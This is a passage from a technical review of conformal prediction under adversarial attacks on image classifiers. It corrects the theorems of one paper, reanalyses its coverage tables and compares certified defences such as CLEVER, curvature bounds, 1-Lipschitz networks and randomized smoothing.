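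When ε_cal is large, the equal-budget result is a better starting point for a linear estimate than the clean data because it is exact. Near ε_test = ε_cal, the slope of coverage is again a density times a mean rate. The density is now that of the attacked scores at q′, and the rate is how fast the scores at q′ rise as ε_test increases. For the best possible attack on a smooth score, this rate is the gradient norm at the attacked input. For a one-step attack, it is the slope of the score in the direction of the step, taken at the end of the step, and it can be smaller than the gradient norm or even negative.

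### Two errors in Qian and Xing's theorems

Theorem 1 in Qian and Xing's November 2025 paper concerns the same situation, with an attack on both the calibration and the test data. In the notation used here, it bounds the difference between coverage and 1 − α by

e + [(2ε_test − ε_cal) ‖∇f‖ − ε_cal·c] h,

plus higher-order terms. Here f is the probability of the true label, and e collects the deviations that exist without an attack. The paper concludes that coverage rises with the calibration attack and falls with the test attack.

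The factor 2ε_test − ε_cal is an algebraic error. The proof splits the test budget into ε_cal and ε_test − ε_cal, which add up to ε_test. The next line has 2ε_test − ε_cal, so it counts the difference ε_test − ε_cal twice. Direct substitution gives

[ε_test ‖∇f‖ − ε_cal·c] h.

With clean calibration data, the theorem therefore predicts twice the correct loss.

The proof also uses the gradient norm of a single test input, ‖∇f‖, in a formula for the coverage of the whole population, so the formula gives a different value for every input when coverage is one number. The norm has to be averaged over the inputs at the threshold, which gives c. The theorem's expression then becomes 2(ε_test − ε_cal)hc, which is twice the correct value for every pair of budgets and is zero when the budgets are equal.

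(There is also a slip in the quantile. When the proof replaces scores with probabilities, it keeps the upper quantile, although the order has reversed. For a 90% target, a random input's probability exceeds that quantile only 10% of the time. Using the lower quantile repairs this.)

Theorem 2 concerns how far the test attack can vary before coverage leaves a tolerance band of ±β around the target. The proof repeats the factor-of-two error and gives a range of length β/(‖∇f‖h). The correct range runs from ε_cal − β/(hc) to ε_cal + β/(hc), so its length is 2β/(hc). With h = c = 1 and a tolerance of two percentage points, the correct range is about 10/255 long and the theorem's is about 5/255.

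These corrections don't change the direction of the effects. For small attacks, coverage still rises with ε_cal and falls with ε_test.

The experiments also use a different norm from the proof. The proof takes a step along the gradient, which is the best direction under an ℓ2 budget, while the experiments use one-step ℓ∞ attacks. The formula still applies if c is the mean ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Qian and Xing left out ℓ2 attacks because these attacks had little effect on networks without adversarial training, but a first-order formula should work best when effects are small.

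### What the coverage tables show

Qian and Xing tested a vision transformer (ViT) and a ResNet-50d on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST and TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. They trained each network either without attacks or with attacks of 4, 8, 12 or 16/255. They calibrated at 8/255 and tested from 2/255 to 14/255, or calibrated at 16/255 and tested from 10/255 to 22/255. The target coverage was always 90%.

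Their tables give coverage and average set size, which is enough to check whether coverage is on target at equal budgets, whether it changes linearly, and whether the slope is the same at both calibration budgets. The tables omit h and the gradient norms, so we can't use them to check the factor of two.

When the attack and calibration budgets are equal, coverage is close to the 90% target. For the ViT, it lies between 89.1% and 91.4% in 38 of the 40 combinations of dataset, training and calibration budget. The other two come from the MNIST network trained at 4/255, for which all 26 rows have zero coverage and empty sets. Calibration under the same attack should give about 90% coverage for any network, so these zeros probably come from a failed run or missing data. The remaining deviations are small but not all due to chance, since the reported 95% interval excludes 90% for four of the ten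 CIFAR-10 combinations.

For the ViT trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and calibrated at 8/255, coverage falls from 93.0% at a test budget of 2/255 to 85.2% at 14/255. Between these budgets, coverage stays within half a percentage point of a straight line connecting the two values. This agrees well with the first-order formula, although the range of test budgets is narrow.

The slopes agree less well. The table shows how many percentage points of coverage each network trained on clean images loses, on average, when the test budget grows by 1/255.

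| Dataset | ViT, ε_cal = 8/255 | ViT, ε_cal = 16/255 | ResNet, ε_cal = 8/255 | ResNet, ε_cal = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 1.31 | 0.88 |
| TinyImageNet | 1.03 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| MNIST | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The expansion around clean data predicts the same slope, hc, at both calibration budgets. But the actual slope halves between them for the ViT on TinyImageNet and falls by almost two thirds for the ResNet on CIFAR-10, so these budgets are too large for the expansion to be accurate.

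Part of the difference comes from the test budgets, which are larger in the 16/255 columns. The two ranges overlap between 10/255 and 14/255, where the ResNet on CIFAR-10 loses 0.40 points per 1/255 at either calibration budget. In the same range, the ViT on TinyImageNet loses 0.88 points per 1/255 when calibrated at 8/255 and 0.70 when calibrated at 16/255, so here the threshold also matters. In the example with normally distributed scores, the loss accelerated as the attack grew, but in most of these runs it slows down. This is likely because the gradient at the clean image becomes a worse guide as the step gets longer, so lengthening a one-step attack adds less and less harm.

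The changing slope also affects the tolerance range. With a tolerance of two points, the range for the ViT on TinyImageNet is about 3.4/255 long when the model is calibrated at 8/255 and 7.9/255 long when it is calibrated at 16/255. Qian and Xing describe such widening as consistent with Theorem 2, but the length of the range doesn't depend on ε_cal in either their formula or the corrected one, so neither predicts it.

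These networks also have very large prediction sets, as Liu and colleagues found for other networks without adversarial training. At equal budgets of 8/255, the ViT's sets average 8.0 of the 10 labels on CIFAR-10 and 160 of the 200 on TinyImageNet. A set can hold at most 1/t labels, where t is the probability threshold, so t must be about 0.6% or less on TinyImageNet. The slopes in the table therefore apply to a threshold too low to be useful to a defender.

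They may also be a poor guide to clean calibration, which the tables don't include. Extending the CIFAR-10 slope of 0.65 down to ε_cal = 0 would predict a coverage of about 85% under a test attack of 8/255. Gendler and colleagues measured a drop to about 30% on CIFAR-10, with a different network and attack, which suggests that the loss can be much larger.

Adversarial training reduces set sizes on CIFAR-10, where the ViT trained at 8/255 averages 2.7 labels at equal budgets of 8/255. Qian and Xing also report substantially smaller sets for TinyImageNet, but training at 8/255 increased the average there from 160 to 178 labels for the ViT and from 166 to 187 for the ResNet.

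### When a larger attack raises coverage

For several adversarially trained networks, coverage moves in the opposite direction from what the theorem predicts. The table shows the ViT's coverage on CIFAR-10 after calibration at 8/255, for four of the five training budgets.

| Test budget | Clean training | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 12/255 | Trained at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 93.0% | 91.3% | 70.7% | 67.1% |
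| 4/255 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 82.6% | 80.1% |
| 6/255 | 90.8% | 91.5% | 87.9% | 87.1% |
| 8/255 | 89.3% | 91.4% | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| 10/255 | 88.2% | 90.8% | 91.2% | 92.2% |
| 12/255 | 86.6% | 90.5% | 91.8% | 93.3% |
| 14/255 | 85.2% | 89.9% | 92.0% | 94.1% |

The network trained at 12/255 gains more than 21 points of coverage as the attack becomes seven times larger. Coverage also rises as the attack grows from 2/255 to 14/255 for the ViTs trained at 12/255 and 16/255 on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, though not at every step. Qian and Xing still state that the results agree with their theorems "across all models and datasets".

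The effect of the calibration attack also reverses. When the CIFAR-10 network trained at 12/255 is tested at 10/255, raising the calibration budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers its coverage from 91.2% to 88.8%, although by the theorem coverage should rise. The abstract of the revised version, listed at the ICML 2026 conference, still states that coverage varies monotonically with the calibration attack and that a defender can use this to control coverage predictably.

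A first-order formula based on the gradient norm can't produce this reversal, because a norm is never negative. The lowest coverage an attacker can achieve can't rise with the budget either, because every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 14/255. For the network trained at 12/255, an attacker with a budget of 14/255 could use the 2/255 perturbations and bring coverage down to 70.7% or less, so the 92.0% in the table is the result of a weak attack.

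The likely explanation is catastrophic overfitting, in which one-step training makes a network resist full-length steps but not shorter ones. In the collapsed network that Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli examined, the most harmful step was about 20% of the training step. For a training budget of 12/255, that would be 2.4/255, close to the 2/255 step where coverage is lowest in the table, which includes no shorter steps. The reversal also appears only at large training budgets, where one-step training is most likely to collapse.

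The set sizes support this reading for CIFAR-10. With calibration and test budgets both at 16/255, the network trained at 12/255 covers 89.9% of true labels with sets that average 1.03 labels. Even if every uncovered image had an empty set, only 13% of the sets could hold two or more labels. So at least 77% of the attacked images have a set containing only the true label, which means the network ranks the true label first on those images. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison reached 75.28% under a stronger attack at half this budget. The one-step attack probably leaves so many correct answers at 16/255 because the network's gradients are misleading.

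The evidence is weaker for TinyImageNet, where the ViTs trained at 12/255 and 16/255 return about 135 of the 200 labels, whereas a collapsed network should look accurate under one-step attacks and have much smaller sets. Another possibility is that some of these networks have adapted to heavily perturbed images and do worse on images that look more like clean ones. The ResNets trained at the same budgets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST show no reversal.

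A multi-step attack would help decide between these explanations. If PGD at 8/255 reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks to almost zero, that would show they had collapsed. If they stayed accurate under both PGD and an attack that uses no gradients, adaptation to strong perturbations would be more likely. In either case, a defender who had tested the CIFAR-10 network trained at 12/255 only at the calibration budget of 8/255 would have seen 90% coverage with sets averaging 1.11 labels. Testing shorter steps as well would have revealed the drop to 70.7%, and calibrating on each example's highest score over all the step lengths would have prevented the drop for those attacks.

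## Turning local gradients into guaranteed bounds

A defender who can't list every possible attack needs a bound that holds for all of them. The defender sees only the attacked input x′, so the bound must hold over the ball around x′. The exact outer set over that ball contains the clean prediction set, so it keeps the coverage guarantee. Replacing each label's lowest score over the ball with a provable lower bound also preserves the guarantee, but can add labels to the set.

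Centring the ball on x′ works because a norm ball is symmetric, so if x′ is within ε of x, then x is within ε of x′. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, point out that other attacks lack this symmetry. If an attacker may switch on two bits of a binary input and switch off five, the defender has to search the inputs reached from x′ by switching five bits on and two off.

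The gradient at x′ alone doesn't supply such a bound, so something has to be known about the rest of the ball.

### Sampling gradients in the ball

The largest gradient norm in the ball, L, would be enough, since no attack within the budget can move the score by more than εL. Weng and colleagues estimate it by sampling, in a method called CLEVER:

1. Draw 1,024 random points in the ball, compute the gradient norm at each, and keep the largest.
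2. Repeat this 500 times.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima, and take its upper end point as the estimate of L.
4. Divide the top label's lead over a chosen rival by this estimate to get a distance.

The third step relies on extreme value theory. If the maximum of a growing sample has a limiting distribution after rescaling, that distribution belongs to one of three families. One of these, the reverse Weibull family, has a finite upper limit, as the maximum of a bounded gradient norm should. For a prediction set, the absolute slack would replace the lead, and the gradient of the score would replace the gradient of the logit difference. Both versions need 512,000 backpropagation passes for one image and one label.

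CLEVER's distances sometimes exceeded the length of a successful attack, which a true lower bound on the distance can never do. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, the ℓ2 distance exceeded the attack's length for 25% of images when the target was the least likely label, and for 23% when it was a random label. For two other ImageNet networks, the share was at most 4%. Weng and colleagues found that most of the excesses were small, and they found none under ℓ∞. However, the ℓ∞ distances were several times shorter than the attacks, which left more room for error.

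The reverse Weibull distribution fitted the sampled maxima well on nearly all images. But a good fit describes only the region the samples reached, which in high dimensions leaves out the inputs an attacker would choose. A typical sample from an ℓ2 ball around a CIFAR-10 image has moved only about 1/55 of the radius in the attacker's direction.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, makes CLEVER fail completely by taking any fragile network and rounding each colour value to one of 255 levels before it enters the network. The rounding function is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so the gradient is zero at randomly sampled points and CLEVER treats the network as constant. The network is still as fragile as before, because rounding only removes some precision from its inputs.

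CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, so Goodfellow replaces each jump in the staircase with a steep ramp, which makes the constant finite. For a CIFAR-10 image, 512,000 samples contain about 1.6 billion colour values. If the ramps take up much less than one part in 1.6 billion of each step, the samples will probably miss them all. He adds that a computer's rounding turns every function into a staircase at a fine enough scale, and that a saturated sigmoid can have a computed gradient of exactly zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so its result remains an estimate.

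### Adding a proven limit on curvature

A point gradient becomes part of a guarantee if we also know that the gradient changes at a rate of at most β. An attack of ℓ2 length r can then move the score by at most r‖g‖₂ + βr²/2. Let a be the absolute slack. Setting the two equal and solving for r gives a distance within which the label cannot cross the threshold:

r = (√(‖g‖₂² + 2βa) − ‖g‖₂) / β.

With a gradient norm of 0.055 and a slack of 0.05, the estimated distance is 0.91. The guaranteed distance is 0.59 if β = 0.1 and 0.27 if β = 1. If the gradient is zero, the estimated distance is infinite, but the guaranteed distance is 1 if β = 0.1.

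The hard part is proving a value for β. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, calculate one from the weights of a fully connected network with smooth activations. They write the matrix of second derivatives as a sum with one term for each hidden layer. Each term combines how fast the layer's inputs respond to the image (squared), how sharply its activation function bends, and how strongly the output depends on the layer. The weights limit the first and last factors, and the activation function limits the bend. The resulting β holds at every input, but it grows quickly with depth because it multiplies together each layer's largest possible stretch.

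Singla and Feizi tested this on handwritten digits, using sigmoid networks with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer. For the rows marked "penalty", they added a small multiple of the curvature bound to the training loss. The fourth column gives the share of correctly classified images whose top label provably stays the same under any attack of ℓ2 length 0.5.

| Layers | Training | Clean accuracy | Guaranteed at 0.5 | Average guaranteed distance |
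|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Standard | 98.4% | 54.2% | 0.485 |
| 3 | Standard | 98.4% | 0.0% | 0.069 |
| 4 | Standard | 98.4% | 0.0% | 0.005 |
| 2 | Penalty | 98.1% | 83.5% | 0.847 |
| 3 | Penalty | 97.7% | 88.3% | 1.078 |
| 4 | Penalty | 97.4% | 89.6% | 1.053 |

The curvature method is close to useless for an ordinary four-layer network. On the same network, CROWN, a verification method that carries bounds from layer to layer, guaranteed an average distance of 0.195. With the penalty, the curvature method guaranteed a larger average distance than CROWN, which reached 0.406.

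These distances come from a sharper calculation than the formula above. Singla and Feizi minimise half the squared distance from the image plus a multiple of the logit difference. If the multiple is small enough for the given β, the distance term outweighs the curvature and the problem is convex, so a computer can solve it exactly. For 44% of the digit images, this found the provably closest point on the decision boundary of a two-layer network trained with a stronger penalty. The approach needs smooth activations, so it doesn't cover ordinary ReLU networks. It should also work for prediction sets that use the raw logit as a score, because the curvature bound holds for each logit separately.

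Averaging over random noise limits curvature in any network, ReLU or not. Let s be a score between 0 and 1, and define the smoothed score

s̄(x,y) = average of s(x+η, y), where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate.

Here σ is a noise level, not the sigmoid function. In a unit direction u, the second derivative of s̄ is the average of s(x+η, y) · (⟨u,η⟩²/σ² − 1)/σ². Since s lies between 0 and 1, this average is largest when s is 1 wherever the second factor is positive and 0 elsewhere, which gives 0.484/σ². Its minimum is −0.484/σ², so β = 0.484/σ² is a valid curvature bound for any network.

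*Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) derives the best possible guarantee from the value and gradient norm of a smoothed function. Suppose a label has a smoothed probability of 0.8 and stays in the prediction set as long as this is above 0.5. The value alone guarantees that the label stays for input changes smaller than 0.84σ. Knowing that the gradient is zero, the most favourable case, raises this distance to 1.27σ. The gain is no larger because the gradient can be zero when harmful regions on opposite sides of the input cancel in the gradient, and an attacker only has to reach one of them.

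Measuring the gradient is also expensive. In its usual form, smoothing averages hard decisions of 0 or 1, which have no useful gradient for backpropagation. With a differentiable network, a few very steep spots could dominate the average and still escape the samples, as in CLEVER. Levine and colleagues instead estimate the squared gradient norm from n pairs of noisy copies. Their bound on the error, which fails with probability at most ω, is

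(4/σ²) √(d ln(1/ω)/n),

where d is the number of colour values. The squared norm itself cannot exceed 0.159/σ². For a CIFAR-10 image and ω = 0.001, the error bound drops below this maximum only after 13 million pairs. Even on digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, the guarantees didn't improve significantly until the number of samples reached ten million. A concurrent estimator reduces the growth from d to √d. Levine and colleagues also propose evaluating the network at x + η and x − η together, which removes the explicit dependence on d, but the gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were modest.

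### Limiting the slope by design

Another option is to build a network whose slope has a known limit everywhere. If no layer increases the ℓ2 distance between two inputs, neither does the whole network, which is then called 1-Lipschitz. Massena and colleagues build such networks with weight matrices kept close to orthogonal, so that they preserve lengths where possible. This makes the limit tighter, because the true slope stays close to 1 instead of shrinking from layer to layer. The last layer ensures that each logit changes by at most 1 per unit of ℓ2 distance.

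If the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, the inner and outer sets around a received input x′ are

- inner: {y : s(x′,y) + Lε ≤ q},
- outer: {y : s(x′,y) − Lε ≤ q}.

Neither formula uses a gradient. The coverage guarantee holds because, if the true label's clean score is at most q, its score after the attack is at most q + Lε, so the label is in the outer set. Adding Lε to every calibration score would raise q by Lε, so protecting the calibration step gives the same sets as protecting the test step.

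When the score is a sigmoid of a single logit, Massena and colleagues can avoid some of the looseness that comes from using one L everywhere. They shift the logit by ε and then apply the sigmoid, which gives the exact worst case for that shift, even where the curve is flat.

They tested the method on ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget of 0.02 and a coverage target of 90%, and compared it with CAS, the noise-averaging method from *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*.

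| Method | Average set size | Coverage | Seconds per image | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAS, 1,024 noisy copies | 1,000 | 100% | 7.92 | 500 |
| 1-Lipschitz network | 111 | 97.4% | 0.012 | 50,000 |

CAS returned every label for every image. The different numbers of images don't explain the gap, since a run of the 1-Lipschitz network on 500 images gave 118.5 labels.

A list of 111 labels is still long, and the budget is tiny. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and the attacked image is stored in whole 8-bit levels, an ℓ2 budget of 0.02 allows one-level changes to at most 26 of the 150,528 colour values in an ImageNet picture of the usual size. The 97.4% coverage also shows that the bound is cautious, though when coverage is guaranteed against the worst attack, it must usually exceed the target on milder inputs.

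The network has to be trained for this purpose. This added only 9.6% to the training time of the network on TinyImageNet, but the constraint can reduce accuracy. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, one of these networks classified 72.6% of clean images correctly, and its ordinary prediction sets averaged 2.07 labels. For an existing network, multiplying the Lipschitz constants of its layers usually gives a very loose limit. The standard attention layers in transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant unless their inputs are bounded.

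### Guaranteeing coverage without enlarging the sets

A defender may prefer to keep the short ordinary sets and find out how low their coverage could fall. Massena and colleagues provide a method for this too. It replaces the gradient norm in the earlier count of estimated distances with L:

1. Calibrate as usual on clean data and fix q.
2. Take n further labelled examples that played no part in calibration.
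3. For each one, compute the guaranteed distance (q − s(x,y))/L of the true label.
4. For a budget ε, count the share of examples whose guaranteed distance is at least ε.

Every example counted in the last step keeps its true label in its prediction set under every attack within the budget. The share of such examples therefore estimates a lower bound on coverage under attack, and a binomial confidence limit accounts for sampling error. The same calculation with the outer set gives an upper bound.

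The limits hold for all budgets at once. This matters because a defender who computes the whole curve and then picks a convenient budget would otherwise invalidate the confidence level. The proof uses the fact that the floor can only fall as ε grows. It is therefore enough to check at most n − 1 budgets, chosen so that the true floor falls by no more than 1/n between neighbouring ones, and to divide the permitted failure probability among them. (The proofs in the appendix subtract an extra 1/n from the floor, which the main theorem leaves out. With 5,000 examples this is 0.02 percentage points.)

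Covering all budgets lowers the guaranteed floor only modestly. Suppose that 80% of 5,000 examples pass at some budget. With a total failure probability of 0.01%, which Massena and colleagues use, each check may fail with probability of about one in a hundred million. The guaranteed floor is then about 76.6%.

Gendler and colleagues had already published a lower bound on the coverage of unprotected sets, but Massena and colleagues found an error in it. Coverage is averaged over draws of the calibration set, while the published bound depends on the particular draw and can therefore exceed the coverage. The proof applies a lemma that requires the quantile level to be chosen in advance, but here the level comes from the same data as the quantile. The paper that introduced CAS repeats the mistake. Using separate examples for the count fixes it.

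### Averaging the score over noise

Noise averaging gives a slope limit without restricting the network. The gradient of the smoothed score s̄ in a unit direction u is the average of s(x+η, y) · ⟨u,η⟩/σ². Suppose that s̄ has a known value. Among all scores between 0 and 1 with this average, the steepest puts ones where ⟨u,η⟩ is largest and zeros elsewhere. Working out the average for this case gives

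‖∇s̄‖₂ ≤ Φ′(Φ⁻¹(s̄))/σ,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ′ is its density. The function Φ⁻¹ has slope 1/Φ′(Φ⁻¹(s̄)) at s̄. By the chain rule, the two factors cancel, so Φ⁻¹(s̄) has a gradient norm of at most 1/σ everywhere. An attack of ℓ2 length ε can therefore move the transformed score by at most ε/σ.

This works even if the original score has jumps, so it also applies to APS. A noise level of 0.25 and a budget of 0.125 give a shift of 0.5. If the threshold for the smoothed score is 0.62, the protected set includes labels with scores up to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.62) + 0.5) = 0.79. More noise makes the shift smaller, but it also makes the image harder to recognise.

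The argument assumes an exact average over infinitely many noisy copies, which nobody can compute for a neural network. Gendler and colleagues, who introduced the method for prediction sets, used a finite sample without correcting for the sampling error. Yan and colleagues show that bounding the error of each calibration score separately does not solve the problem, because all the bounds must hold at once. If each of 10,000 scores has a bound that holds with probability 99.9%, and the errors are independent, the probability that all the bounds hold is only 0.0045%.

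Their solution is to treat the finite-sample average as the score. Calibration and test examples receive noise in the same way, so these averages are still exchangeable. The only errors that need a bound are those of the true label's average at the clean and the attacked test input. With N noisy copies, Hoeffding's inequality limits each error to

b = √(ln(1/ω)/(2N)),

except with probability ω. The protected set contains every label whose sampled average is at most

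Φ(Φ⁻¹(q + b) + ε/σ) + b,

where q now comes from calibration at a coverage of 1 − α + 2ω, to pay for the two possible failures. (If q + b reaches 1, the set contains all labels.)

This correction can be much larger than the effect of the attack. For N = 256 and ω = 0.001, b is 0.116. With a threshold of 0.62 and a shift of 0.5, the correction raises the limit from 0.79 to 0.99, so the prediction set includes almost every label. When Yan and colleagues applied the corrected method to the original scores, it returned all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet.

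They then changed the score before averaging. One transformation replaces each score with its rank among 500 separate examples and applies a very steep sigmoid at the 90th percentile. It leaves ordinary prediction sets unchanged, apart from ties, but makes most scores nearly 0 or 1. Few smoothed scores then lie close to the threshold, so a given shift admits fewer labels. At a budget of 0.125, average set sizes fell to 2.29 on CIFAR-10 and 26.1 on CIFAR-100. Using 4,096 noisy copies instead of 256 reduced the CIFAR-10 average to 1.82. On ImageNet, where they also used a tighter error bound, the sets averaged 59 labels at a budget of 0.25.

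So smoothing does not always return the full list on ImageNet, although it did in the comparison with the 1-Lipschitz network. Both studies used a ratio ε/σ of 0.5. The correction for finite sampling is a likely cause of the difference, because Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report that it inflates CAS's sets considerably with fewer than 2,000 noisy copies. Yan and colleagues also used a network trained on noisy images, while Massena and colleagues used standard training for CAS on ImageNet.

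### Fewer noisy copies

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski go all the way to scores of 0 and 1. A label passes if at least a share p of its noisy copies score at or below a cut-off. The defender fixes p, for instance at 0.6, and calibrates the cut-off so that the true label passes on 90% of clean examples. An attack can lower a share of p to no less than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ).

With a shift of 0.5, the formula turns 0.6 into 0.40, so the protected set admits every label that passes on at least 40% of the noisy copies of x′. The formula depends on p, not on the image, so one calculation covers all calibration and test examples, whereas CAS needs at least one for each calibration or test point. Averages of zeros and ones also allow tighter error bounds than averages of arbitrary values. On CIFAR-10, about 150 noisy copies were enough to produce small prediction sets, while earlier methods needed around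 10,000.

*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one noisy copy per image. It protects the coverage rate instead of the individual scores. For a given clean image, the probability that the noisy copy's set misses the true label is itself a smoothed function, so an attack can raise a miss probability of m to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + ε/σ). This expression is concave in m, so by Jensen's inequality the same limit applies to the average over images. To keep the miss rate under attack at or below α, the defender calibrates on noisy copies with the stricter error rate

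α′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − ε/σ).

For α = 0.1 and a shift of 0.5, α′ is 0.037, so the defender calibrates for 96.3% coverage. A shift of 1 requires 98.9%. The defender does not correct for finite sampling, because the guarantee already averages over the single draw of noise. But the set depends on that draw, so the same image can get different labels on different runs.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use the same idea to replace a compute-heavy guarantee for the top label with a rule that takes little compute. The rule approves a prediction if its probability on one noisy copy exceeds a cut-off. To set the cut-off, they run the full smoothing guarantee on a few hundred calibration images and limit how often the rule approves images that lack the guarantee. The expected share of future inputs on which the rule approves a prediction changed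 by an attack is then at most 5%. This bound on the average error rate does not guarantee any single approval or the coverage of prediction sets.

On ImageNet, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.14, full smoothing guaranteed the correct top label for 56.1% of images and needed 2,000 passes through the network per image. The faster rule accepted correct labels for 48.5% of images with 51 passes, 50 of them to choose the label. In the same comparison, the best guarantee without noise came from a 2026 network with a different architecture and covered 41.2% of images with a single pass.

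### Comparing the guarantees

Formal verification is the main alternative for a network trained without a slope limit. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* uses it to bound scores and can handle ℓ∞ attacks directly. But the computation grows quadratically with the number of neurons and layers, and the bounds get looser as networks grow. Massena and colleagues could not run the verification methods on ImageNet, and their own method gave smaller prediction sets on CIFAR-10.

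The table summarizes the approaches. All set sizes are for a 90% coverage target, but the networks and budgets differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods.

| Approach | What it guarantees | Norm | Work per image | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled gradients (CLEVER) | Nothing | Any ℓp | 512,000 backpropagation passes per label | – |
| Curvature bound | Distance for each input | ℓ2 | Convex optimisation | – |
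| 1-Lipschitz network | Coverage | ℓ2 | One forward pass | CIFAR-10: 1.72 at 0.03; ImageNet: 111 at 0.02 |
| Noise averaging (Yan and colleagues) | Coverage | ℓ2 | 256 forward passes | CIFAR-10: 2.29 at 0.125; ImageNet: 59 at 0.25 |
| Formal verification | Coverage | ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Grows quickly with the network | Not feasible on ImageNet |
| Cheap rule for the top label | Average error rate | ℓ2 | 51 forward passes | – |

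All of the ℓ2 guarantees fall far short of the conventional ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, that budget allows changes of ℓ2 length up to 1.74, about 14 times the 0.125 in the table. With a noise level of 0.25, the transformed score could shift by about 7, and the prediction set would then include nearly every label.

The methods that guarantee coverage never use the gradient norm at the received input. But a defender can use it to check the claimed slope limit L, which is wrong if the gradient norm exceeds it at any input. The gradient norm also helps show how cautious a guarantee is. Suppose a label in a 1-Lipschitz network has a logit 0.1 above the threshold, so the guaranteed distance is 0.1. If the gradient norm is 0.8, the estimated distance is 0.125, and a step of about that length along the gradient will probably remove the label. If a forward pass at the new input confirms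 this, the true distance lies between 0.1 and the length of that step. If the gradient norm is instead 0.05, the estimated distance is 2, and the defender has a reason to run a multi-step attack on this label to find out whether the guarantee is too cautious or the gradient is misleading.
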